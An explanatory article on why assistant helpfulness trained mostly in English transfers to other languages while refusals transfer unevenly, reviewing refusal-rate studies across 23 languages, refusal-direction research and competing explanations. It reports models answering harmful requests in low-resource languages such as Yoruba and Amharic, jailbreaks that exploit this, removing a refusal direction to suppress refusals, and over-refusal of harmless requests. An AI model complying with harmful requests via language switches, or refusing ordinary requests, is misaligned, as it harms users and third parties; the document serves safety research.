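# How helpfulness and refusals trained in English carry over to other languages

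## The observation and the terms needed to discuss it

Large language models are programs that generate text. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of writing, most of it from the web, and then on a far smaller set of examples showing how an assistant should behave. Those examples are usually mostly in English, but the finished model also helps people who write in French or Indonesian. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, which means that a behaviour trained in one language appears in another where it was not trained. Assistants also learn to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. This behaviour transfers less reliably than helpfulness, and the transfer fails most often in languages with little written material online.

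The part of this observation about helpfulness goes back to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions and released in early 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that an automatic language classifier labeled over 96% of about 110,000 items in the model's tuning data as English. The team suspected that the true share was 99% or higher because the classifier made mistakes. That leaves at most about 4,400 items, and perhaps fewer than 1,100, for at least 20 other languages, including Spanish, Swahili and Tibetan.

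InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages anyway. When the team asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, the original GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The evidence is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues chose prompts that illustrated the effect (though they did not hand-pick the outputs) and did not track the behaviour quantitatively. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The frog story is not a pure case of transfer either, since French was one of the languages with a few examples in the tuning data. Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, was unsure why the ability had spread. According to a write-up of his talk by the data-labelling company Scale (2022), he suspected that the variety of customers' uses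 contributed.

Tests of later models show that refusals carry over unevenly to other languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three openly available models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with much web text but 43.9% in languages with little. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), an evaluation in which human annotators made the final judgments, also reports that safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) were generally weaker outside English.

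### How a model learns to help and to refuse

In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Most of its ability in any language, whether French or Yoruba, comes from this stage. But predicting text is different from answering a request. GPT-3's reply to the frog prompt makes some sense as a prediction, because a writing assignment on the web may well appear in a list of other writing assignments.

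The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 requests.

Preference tuning then uses judgements of which answer is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score *r* that reproduced their choices. The scores have a precise meaning. For two answers A and B to one prompt,

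P(a contractor prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a larger lead for A means that a contractor is more likely to choose it. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the instruction-tuned version.

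The two tuning stages are small next to pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, put them at less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, and concluded that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. A few thousand English demonstrations cannot teach a model French, but they may change how it uses the French it learned in pretraining.

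OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful in both tuning stages but did not train it to refuse. It told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, and it left refusals for later work. The finished model followed most instructions, even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. OpenAI described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

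Developers can teach refusal with the same tools. A demonstration can show the assistant declining, and a ranking can place a polite refusal above a compliant answer. Ouyang and colleagues expected their techniques to extend to refusals, and they saw the main danger, that a model might over-generalise and refuse innocuous instructions. But they had no refusals to measure in any language, so the InstructGPT result alone cannot establish the contrast between helping and refusing. Comparing it with refusal rates from models released years later would mix up differences between behaviours with differences between models, so a fair comparison needs both behaviours from the same model.

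### Resource tiers

Researchers sort languages by how much text is available for training and speak of high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues draw the lines by a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages:

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in the study |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
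| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The cut-offs are conventions. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) also puts the low-resource line at 0.1% of online content, but notes that no universal cut-off exists. It compares a language's share of websites with its share of the world's population as well. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analyzed 150 papers that use the term and found limited consensus on what it means and several interacting factors behind it.

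Aziz and colleagues use web share because developers rarely disclose what they train on, and they call it a coarse proxy. Developers filter web text and add other material, so a model's training data can differ a good deal from the web at large. The share also depends on what one counts. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology of websites, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it could determine. A count of sites gives a small blog the same weight as a vast news archive, whereas a count of pages, such as Common Crawl's, does not. The language labels are also uncertain, because at this scale only software can assign them. As recently as February 2026, Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduced a test of how well such software identifies 109 languages in web text. The same problem appears in the uncertainty over whether InstructGPT's English share is 96% or 99%.

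Web share, however well counted, is at best a proxy for the text a model saw in pretraining. Refusals come from tuning data, and a language could be common on the web yet almost absent from the examples of refusal. Japanese may be such a case, although nobody outside the companies can check. It is in the high-resource tier, but Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* also lists Japanese, with Korean and Swahili, among the languages where at least one model resisted jailbreaks particularly badly. The tiers are useful for describing averages but much less useful for predicting what a given model will do in a given language.

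### Measuring refusal

The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, so higher is better. The harmless refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that it declines, so lower is better. Selectivity is the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless refusal rate, in percentage points.

An invented example shows why both rates are necessary. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 acceptable requests in each of two languages. It declines 45 of the harmful requests in both languages, but it also declines 2 acceptable requests in language A and 40 in language B. The harmful refusal rate is 45% in both, while selectivity is 43 points in language A and 5 in language B, where the model is close to refusing at random. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, behaved much as in language B when tested in Yoruba. It declined 43.5% of harmful and 39.8%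 of harmless requests, a selectivity of 3.7 points. It would be a mistake to read the 43.5% as a partly working safeguard. Selectivity alone can also mislead, since a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score zero.

Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal, because models sometimes open with a warning and then supply part of what the user wanted. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports such answers in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. Aziz and colleagues count any answer with substantive requested content as a non-refusal, whatever caveats surround it. They had another language model label the answers, then checked 600 of its labels by hand, all for answers in low-resource languages. The human and automatic labels agreed in 92.5% of cases. Of the 45 disagreements, 32 were answers that the model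 had labelled as refusals and the human annotators had not, so the published refusal rates for these languages are probably a little too high.

### Three senses of "helpfulness transfers"

Refusal has a fairly clear definition, but the claim that helpfulness transfers can mean three different things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Helpfulness can carry over in the sense that the model treats a request in another language as a request and tries to fulfil it. This struck the InstructGPT team, and it is roughly what a harmless refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests a model declines, measures. In low-resource languages that rate averages just under 10% across the three models of Aziz and colleagues, so the models attempt, or at least do not decline, most acceptable requests.

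Helpfulness in another language can mean that the model answers in the user's language. InstructGPT often failed to do this, and a user who reads no English gets little from a good English answer. The refusal rate on harmless requests does not capture this failure, because an answer in the wrong language does not count as a refusal.

Or it can mean that the answer is correct and useful, which is what users care about and where the claim is weakest. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scores the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. The standard version of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) averages 3.93 in high-resource languages and 2.67 in low-resource ones. The 70-billion-parameter version averages 4.60 and 4.01, so the gap is smaller in the larger model but remains. Aziz and colleagues gave their three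 models a harder test, Global-MMLU, in Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. It is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. Before the researchers intervened, the models' accuracy was between 23.0% and 34.5%. These models are small, and multiple-choice exams test only one kind of help, but a model can evidently keep accepting requests in a language in which it gets few answers right.

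So the contrast between helping and refusing is sharp only when "helping" means attempting the task. If it means giving good answers, both behaviours get worse in low-resource languages. It is hard to say which gets worse by more, because a drop of 1.26 points on a five-point scale can't be compared directly with a drop of 44 percentage points in refusals. Attempting the task is also the least demanding of these behaviours, because a model can do it for every request without distinguishing harmful requests from acceptable ones in the language used, as it must to refuse selectively.

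The larger question is whether that asymmetry shows that a model represents helping and refusing differently internally, with helping as a general disposition that applies in any language and refusing as a narrower habit tied to the languages in which the model learned it. The refusal rates are compatible with that reading, but also with several others, including poor recognition of harm and too few refusal examples in training.

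## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, later asked on Twitter why the model followed instructions in other languages when almost all of its tuning was in English. His team still did not know. Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, discussed the question. Their replies explain why helpfulness transfers but not why refusals lag behind.

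One contributor suggested an explanation based on circuits, the parts of a network that work together on a task. On this view, a language model does much of its work in abstract, language-neutral circuits, while other circuits translate text into and out of a shared form. Tuning mostly changes the abstract circuits, and the translating circuits work as before, so a change made with English examples also appears in French. This was a guess, and another contributor asked whether anyone had established that tuning changes the abstract circuits.

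The person who started the thread thought that following instructions was a "natural abstraction". The term comes from a hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, that some concepts summarise the world so well that very different learners will all arrive at them. If so, the only sensible way for a model that has learned to follow instructions in English to behave in Chinese is to follow them there too. The same person contrasted this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to reach a coin at a particular spot. That agent could learn to seek either the coin or the spot, and the two goals would lead to different behaviour once the coin was gone.

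Another contributor could not derive the result from the arguments for natural abstractions, and worried that the phrase was being used in place of an explanation. A further reply similarly argued that people can expect a result without being able to explain it, as people in 10,000 BC would have expected lightning to start fires without knowing how.

Declining harmful requests, like helpfulness, seems natural to carry into a new language, and developers teach both with the same tools. If either fact fully explained transfer, refusals should transfer about as well as helpfulness. They don't, so something must differ between the two behaviours, and there are at least five accounts of what it is.

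### Directions and harmfulness scores

Some of the accounts make claims about a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers record the activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a line in the space of activations along which harmfulness varies. In the version that Aziz and colleagues use,

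*v* = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖ and *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*,

where the two μ's are the averages, *h*(*x*) is the activation for request *x* at one of the model's layers (its successive stages of processing), and *s*(*x*) is the request's harmfulness score.

Researchers can also add the direction to a model's activations, which tends to produce refusals, or remove it, which tends to suppress them. These interventions test whether changing the activations affects the model's behavior, while a score tests only whether information about harm is present.

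Aziz and colleagues call their line a harmfulness direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, build theirs in much the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, but call it a refusal direction. A finding that languages share "the refusal direction" may therefore partly reflect how models represent harm.

### The two-representations account

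On this account, tuning leaves a model with a general disposition to help and a narrower habit of refusing, tied to the languages in which it learned to refuse. The best argument for it is analogous to the CoinRun example. "Follow the instruction" has one obvious meaning in a new language, but a model can fit a set of English refusal examples in at least two ways. It can learn to decline harmful requests, or to decline requests that resemble the English ones it saw. Both rules give the right answers in training, but a model that learned the second may comply with a harmful request in Yoruba.

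The closest published position is probably Upadhyaya and Sikdar's in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026). They studied three models in eight languages using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. They compared features that predict harmful answers, features that predict safe answers or refusals, and features that identify the language of the request. They conclude that in the Llama and Qwen models the refusal features are more tied to language than the harm features, so refusal is harder to transfer than harm detection.

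Upadhyaya and Sikdar's measurements support this less clearly than their conclusion suggests. In the middle layers of Llama, the harm features became more entangled with language while the refusal-side features became less so. Near Llama's output, languages shared more of the refusal-side features than of the harm features. In Gemma, the third model, both kinds stayed largely separate from language in the late layers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also compare refusing with detecting harm, whereas the two-representations account compares refusing with helping, so evidence that refusal is tied to language would support only half of that account.

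### The weak-recognition account

Wang and colleagues think that refusal works in much the same way in every language but that models often fail to tell harmful requests from harmless ones outside English. In their work with 14 languages, removing a direction computed from English requests made models comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages too. The directions they computed from different languages were also roughly parallel. The harmful requests that models answered lay between the harmful and harmless groups, where one would expect requests that a model could not classify. Aziz and colleagues attribute a similar view to Verma and Bharadwaj (2025).

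Poor understanding is an attractive explanation because it assumes only one weakness, which models already show in low-resource languages. A model that scores near chance on a multiple-choice exam in Amharic may well fail to recognize that an Amharic request is dangerous.

But poor recognition does not by itself explain why models tend to err by complying. A model that cannot tell whether a request is harmful could just as well refuse it. The explanation must also assume that models refuse only when they find enough evidence of harm, and that an unclear request does not provide it.

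### The weak-link account

Aziz and colleagues hold that the model often detects harm in a low-resource language, but that detecting it fails to trigger a refusal. This explanation requires detection and refusal to be separate steps, since otherwise the model could not do the first without the second.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. Chat systems add a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark where the answer begins. At the end of the request, the models' activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the added tokens they grouped by whether the model refused. When the researchers left those tokens out, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused 58.9% of the same harmful instructions, down from 96.0%. So a model can lose many of its refusals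 for reasons unrelated to how harmful the request is.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026) reach a similar view in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, based on Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They found that the model represents harm in nearly the same direction in all six languages they tested, and they locate the failure in the later steps that turn that signal into a refusal.

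The account still has to explain why the link is weaker in some languages. Aziz and colleagues suggest that harmful requests in low-resource languages get lower harmfulness scores, so fewer reach the range where the model refuses. This is close to the weak-recognition account, since a lower score could also be called weaker recognition. To separate the two, one can check whether harmful requests still score above harmless ones in the same language. If they do, the model has the information it needs but fails to use it.

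### The default account

Perhaps a tuned model helps by default. To attempt a task, it has to recognize that the text is a request and roughly what the task is. To refuse selectively, it must also recognize that the request is harmful and stop itself from answering. When the model understands a request less well, refusal would therefore fail first, and the model would answer as usual. The weak-recognition explanation lacked this assumption that helping is the default, which explains why a model answers a request that is unclear to it.

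Replying to rpglover64 (2023) in the LessWrong discussion *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, a user called Jozdien argued that GPT-3 could already follow instructions before OpenAI tuned it, but that this ability was hidden behind the more general task of continuing text. If so, GPT-3 had little to learn about helping from tuning, which fits OpenAI's view that tuning mostly unlocks existing abilities. But GPT-3's response to the frog prompt shows that it did not help by default before tuning.

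The account fits the Yoruba results poorly. Qwen2.5-7B declined harmless requests in Yoruba almost as often as harmful ones, and Aziz and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B declined 30.4% of harmless requests in that language. If models helped whenever they failed to understand a request, they should rarely refuse harmless ones. The models may have a second fallback, such as replying that they do not understand, which a judge could count as a refusal. Reading the answers could test this guess.

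### The coverage account

A simpler explanation is that developers give models many varied examples of helping but a much narrower set of refusals, mostly in English. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) makes the general argument that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining, so models keep their abilities on inputs that safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats this argument and adds that safety training on limited data tends to overfit to the patterns in that data.

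*All Languages Matter* (2023) applied a similar idea to languages. It tested four widely used models, and each gave unsafe answers more often outside English. ChatGPT did best overall. The paper suggests this may be because OpenAI had put more effort into safety, mostly in English. It concluded that safety training needed to catch up with the models' ability in other languages.

On this account, helpfulness might have transferred as badly as refusals if developers had trained it on a few thousand English requests about a few topics, so refusing need not be a special kind of behaviour. The account also fits Long Ouyang's suspicion that the variety of customers' uses helped InstructGPT's helpfulness spread.

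*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that tuning models on English preferences alone made them less toxic in other languages. How well this worked in a given language could be predicted from how well the model matched sentences in that language with their English translations. So a safety behaviour can transfer without examples in every language, provided that the model represents the languages similarly. This counts against both the simplest version of the coverage account, in which each language needs its own examples, and the idea that safety behaviour is always tied to its training language. But the experiment covered only high- and medium-resource languages, and writing less toxic text is a different behaviour from refusing a request.

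### What each account predicts

The accounts differ on four things that researchers can measure. The last concerns conditional behaviours other than refusal, such as admitting ignorance, which a model should do only when it doesn't know the answer. As with refusal, something must interrupt an ordinary answer, but the trigger is a gap in the model's knowledge rather than harm.

| Account | Does refusal use the same direction in every language? | Are harmful and harmless requests separable where refusal fails? | Does equal training in helping and refusing transfer equally? | Do other conditional behaviours also weaken? |
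|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-representations | No | Probably | No, refusing transfers less | Only if the model also learned them as narrow habits |
| Weak-recognition | Yes | Poorly or not at all | No, unless the model also recognises harm in the new language | Not for this reason, since the fault lies in recognising harm |
| Weak-link | Yes for harm, perhaps not for the step that produces the refusal | Yes | Probably not, unless training also strengthens the link | Not necessarily |
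| Default | Probably | Less well than in English | No, helping needs less training | Yes |
| Coverage | Depends on what training changed | Either is possible | Yes | Yes, if their training was equally narrow |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. The two-representations account is about how the model stores refusal, so it does not strictly require the model to recognise harm in every language. The table lists this prediction as "probably" because knowledge of what is harmful comes largely from pretraining, which covers many languages. The coverage account does not directly predict anything about activations, so it could be right whatever researchers find in them.

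Refusal directions can differ between languages even if the languages share one refusal mechanism. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, applied the method of Wang and colleagues to three more languages in one Qwen model. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions diverged from it. A direction is the difference between two averages, so when the averages are nearly equal, it is mostly noise and could point anywhere. The weak-recognition account therefore also predicts divergent directions in the languages a model understands worst. Ivanova describes the Bashkir and Tajik directions as too weak or noisy to change refusals reliably. When she removed the English direction, the model complied with nearly every harmful request in both languages, including most of the few it had previously refused. Her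 results fit a shared mechanism that receives little input at least as well as they fit separate mechanisms.

The best test of the coverage account is to train a model on examples of helping and refusing that match in number, languages, range of topics and variety of wording. If refusing still transferred worse than helping, narrow coverage could not be the whole explanation. If the gap closed, there would be little reason to think that a model must store the two behaviours differently.

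Whether models admit ignorance matters most for the default account. If models also stopped admitting ignorance in low-resource languages, poor recognition of harm could not explain it, because the questions need not involve harm. Narrow training coverage could explain it, since developers may teach this behaviour mostly in English too. Distinguishing the default account from the coverage account would therefore require both matched training and a test of a second conditional behaviour.

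### One mechanism can produce the whole pattern

An invented example shows why we cannot use refusal rates to tell these accounts apart. Suppose a model gives every request a harmfulness score and refuses when the score is above 0. The scores for each kind of request follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The model then refuses a share Φ(mean score) of those requests, where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

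| Requests | Mean score | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English | 1.2 | Φ(1.2) ≈ 88% |
| Harmful, in a low-resource language | −0.15 | Φ(−0.15) ≈ 44% |
| Harmless | −1.3 | Φ(−1.3) ≈ 10% |

These shares match the average refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured, with the rate for harmless requests taken from low-resource languages. Yet the imaginary model has one score, one threshold, one way of refusing and no habit tied to English. Harmful requests in the low-resource language score lower on average, and many fall below the threshold.

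In this threshold model, the language model keeps helping because most harmless requests already score below the threshold. If poor understanding lowered their scores by 1.35, the same amount as for harmful requests, their mean would fall to −2.65, and the language model would refuse about 0.4% of them instead of 10%. The same drop in scores that halves refusals of harmful requests would therefore make it answer slightly more harmless ones. Judged by its responses alone, the language model would seem to have generalised helpfulness but not refusal.

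The example so far is a case of weak recognition. One measure of how well the scores separate harmful from harmless requests is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. For these bell curves, the probability is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the two means. This is about 96% in English (*d* = 2.5) and about 79% in the low-resource language (*d* = 1.15).

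A weak link between recognising harm and refusing can produce exactly the same refusal rates. Suppose the model recognises harm in the low-resource language as well as it does in English, with mean scores of 1.2 for harmful requests and −1.3 for harmless ones, but the refusal step receives a degraded copy of the score, lowered by 1.53 and with added random noise that has a spread of 1.93. The copy has a total spread of √(1² + 1.93²) ≈ 2.17. The model then refuses Φ((1.2 − 1.53)/2.17) ≈ 44% of harmful requests and Φ((−1.3 − 1.53)/2.17) ≈ 10% of harmless ones. Counting refusals could not distinguish the two models, but reading the original scores would show 96% separation between harmful and harmless requests in this model and 79% in the other.

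Two separate refusal mechanisms, one for each language, could also produce these rates. Behaviour therefore does not rule out the two-representations account, but cannot establish it, because a single mechanism explains the same rates more simply. Real scores may not follow bell curves with equal spreads, and these numbers do not estimate what happens inside any actual model. Aziz and colleagues measured scores in three models and found that harmful requests score lower in low-resource languages, though their scores mostly remain separable from those of harmless requests.

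### Which accounts can be true together

The coverage account proposes a cause for the gap, while the other accounts describe what goes wrong in the finished model. Narrow training could teach a model a habit tied to English, or it could leave the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it weak in languages that rarely appeared in the refusal examples. Evidence for either fault would not count against narrow coverage as the cause. However, the claim that coverage explains the whole gap conflicts with the claim that refusals would transfer worse than helpfulness even after matched training.

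The default account can also be combined with others. It describes what happens when a refusal fails to trigger, while weak recognition and weak links are two possible reasons for that failure. Only one of these reasons can apply to a single failure, because the model either had a usable signal of harm or did not. Across many requests, both can be common, and the balance can vary by model and language.

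A weak link can coexist with part of the two-representations account. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts whose use was most strongly associated with harmful requests in each language. In a middle layer, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language, but in the last layer it shared at most two. The languages could therefore share the recognition of harm but differ in the later steps that produce a refusal. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the researchers chose the experts for their association with harmful requests, not for their part in producing refusals. They call the pattern only a candidate explanation of the gap.

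*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) also allows for a mixture, in which refusal depends partly on neurons (single units of the network) shared with English and partly on neurons specific to a language. It first identifies the neurons that contribute to refusals in one language, then finds which of them also do so in English. The mixture could differ from one language to the next.

The strict versions of two accounts conflict. If refusal uses the same mechanism in every language and fails only because the model does not recognise harm, then the two-representations account is wrong that refusing is a habit tied to English. That account also claims that the model stores helping in a language-neutral form, and finding that the refusal step differs between languages would not show this.

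## Measurements of finished models, language by language

Refusal rates don't show which of these accounts is right, but any correct account has to fit them. Researchers began collecting them in 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages that it refused in English. According to Aziz and colleagues, Deng and colleagues found that the fewer resources a language had, the more unsafe answers models gave. Later studies cover more languages, and some also include harmless requests. Their results vary more than those two findings suggest.

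### The PolyRefuse dataset

Much of the detailed evidence comes from one dataset, PolyRefuse. To build it, Wang and colleagues took harmful English requests from three collections used to test safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They translated these requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. Because every language has the same requests, one language cannot look worse just because its requests were harder, unless the translation changed them.

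Wang and colleagues gave three open models 572 harmful requests in each language. They translated the answers back into English and used another model, WildGuard, to classify each one as refusing or complying. The table shows the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, so lower is better. The tiers come from Aziz and colleagues.

| Language | Tier | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
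|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | High | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | High | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | High | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | High | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | High | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | High | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Polish | High | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Chinese | High | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | High | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
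| Arabic | Medium | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Thai | Medium | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | Medium | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | Low | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba was an outlier. Llama complied with harmful requests more than 40 times as often in Yoruba as in English. Gemma, the most cautious of the three models, still complied with over half of the Yoruba requests.

Yoruba is the only low-resource language in the table, so these results cannot show whether other low-resource languages show the same pattern. Among the remaining 13 languages, share of web text predicts compliance poorly. Llama complied about four times as often in Japanese as in Arabic, although Japanese has far more web text. Korean and Japanese were the worst languages after Yoruba for all three models. Distance from English in script and grammar is not enough to explain this, since Arabic is also distant and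 Llama did fairly well in it.

The table also leaves out harmless requests, without which one cannot compute selectivity.

### Twenty-three languages, with harmless requests

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to nine more languages, five of them low-resource, again using Google Translate. They also measured how often the same three models declined 500 harmless requests in each language.

| Tier | Qwen, harmful refusal | Llama, harmful refusal | Gemma, harmful refusal | Average, harmful refusal | Average, harmless refusal |
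|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85.6% | 83.5% | 94.5% | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Medium | 74.4% | 69.8% | 92.5% | 78.9% | 1.7% |
| Low | 28.8% | 32.5% | 70.3% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The average refusal rate for harmful requests falls by 9 points from high- to medium-resource languages, then by 35 points from medium- to low-resource languages. Gemma's rate falls by only 2 points in the first step and 22 in the second, so someone who tested it only in high- and medium-resource languages would conclude that its refusals carry over almost perfectly.

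Refusal of harmless requests stays low, as Aziz and colleagues say, but it rises about ninefold from high-resource to low-resource languages. Yoruba accounts for much of that rise. Without it, the low-resource average is 6.5%, still about six times the high-resource figure. Average selectivity falls from roughly 87 points in high-resource languages to 34 in low-resource ones, and about a sixth of that loss comes from the additional refusals of harmless requests.

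A uniform drop in harmfulness scores can't be the whole explanation, because in the invented threshold model described earlier it made refusals of harmless requests rarer, while the real models refuse more harmless requests. Scores may also become noisier, which would push some harmless requests over the threshold, or the automatic judge may mistake confused answers for refusals.

The averages hide a very wide spread. Each cell below gives harmful refusal first and harmless refusal second.

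| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 86.2% / 1.0% |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% | 72.7% / 14.4% |
| Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 40.2% / 8.0% | 54.9% / 3.8% |
| Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% | 44.8% / 5.2% | 74.3% / 5.4% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% | 40.9% / 4.8% | 67.0% / 5.8% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 20.8% / 9.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% |

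In Swahili, Gemma declined 86.2% of harmful requests and 1.0% of harmless ones, which is close to what a developer would want. It declined a larger share of harmful requests than Llama did in German (81.3%). So refusals can work well in a low-resource language, at least on these requests.

In Amharic, Qwen declined 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, a difference small enough to be sampling error. It answered nearly all requests, whether or not they were harmful.

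Refusal rates for the same requests in the same language can thus differ by almost 70 points between models. A language's small share of the web cannot explain that difference by itself. Gemma may have seen more Amharic and Swahili text in pretraining, which would favour an explanation based on understanding. Its developer, Google, may instead have used more multilingual examples of refusal, which would favour the coverage account. The rates are consistent with either explanation, but harder to reconcile with a version of the two-representations account in which refusing always stays tied to English, unless Google trained Gemma to refuse in these languages directly.

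Amharic fits the default account better than Yoruba does. Qwen showed near-zero selectivity in both languages, but it attempted about 95% of harmless requests in Amharic and only about 60% in Yoruba.

### Whether the help is any good

Even in Amharic, an attempted answer may be useless to the user. Competence can be compared with selectivity in four languages using Aziz and colleagues' scores on Global-MMLU, the four-option exam on which guessing would earn 25%. Each cell gives exam accuracy, followed by selectivity in percentage points.

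| Model | Swahili | Amharic | Sinhala | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% / 13.9 | 26.2% / −1.0 | 28.0% / 29.8 | 27.9% / 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5% / 37.8 | 30.3% / 2.8 | 33.4% / 36.1 | 25.3% / 11.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.9% / 85.2 | 23.1% / 58.3 | 27.7% / 61.2 | 23.0% / 36.2 |

Nine of the twelve accuracy scores are within four points of chance. In Swahili, Gemma even reverses the usual contrast, refusing well but doing badly on the exam.

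The scores may be misleading. Gemma has the lowest average accuracy of the three models (25.7%) but by far the highest average selectivity (60.2 points). It could not sort harmful from harmless Swahili requests that well without understanding a fair amount of Swahili. Perhaps sorting requests is much easier than answering exam questions. A model may be able to tell from a few words that a request is about violence, but to answer a question about law or chemistry it has to understand the whole sentence and have some specialist knowledge.

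The other possibility is that the exam scores are too low. Gemma scored below 25% in Amharic and Yoruba, which is worse than guessing. This can happen when a model keeps choosing the same wrong letter, or when it answers in a form that the scoring software cannot match to an option. In either case, the score would be a poor measure of how well the model understands the language.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports somewhat better results. The smaller Llama model's correctness scores in low-resource languages average 2.67 out of 5, which is poor but well above the minimum of 1. This suggests that near-chance accuracy on an exam understates how useful a model's answers are. But the tasks and languages differ from those of Aziz and colleagues, so the comparison does not settle whether their exam scores are accurate.

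Within each model, the languages with better exam scores also tend to have higher selectivity. On both measures, Gemma does best in Swahili, followed by Sinhala, Amharic and Yoruba; Llama does best in Swahili and Sinhala; and Qwen does best in Sinhala and worst in Amharic. One would expect this if refusal depends partly on understanding. But the comparison covers only four languages, and some of the differences in accuracy are a fraction of a point.

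### The safety institutes' joint test

The evaluation behind *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* relied much more on people. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how government institutes and offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Malay, Telugu and Swahili. The English test set contained 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers checked the translations, though the testers used only part of the set in some languages.

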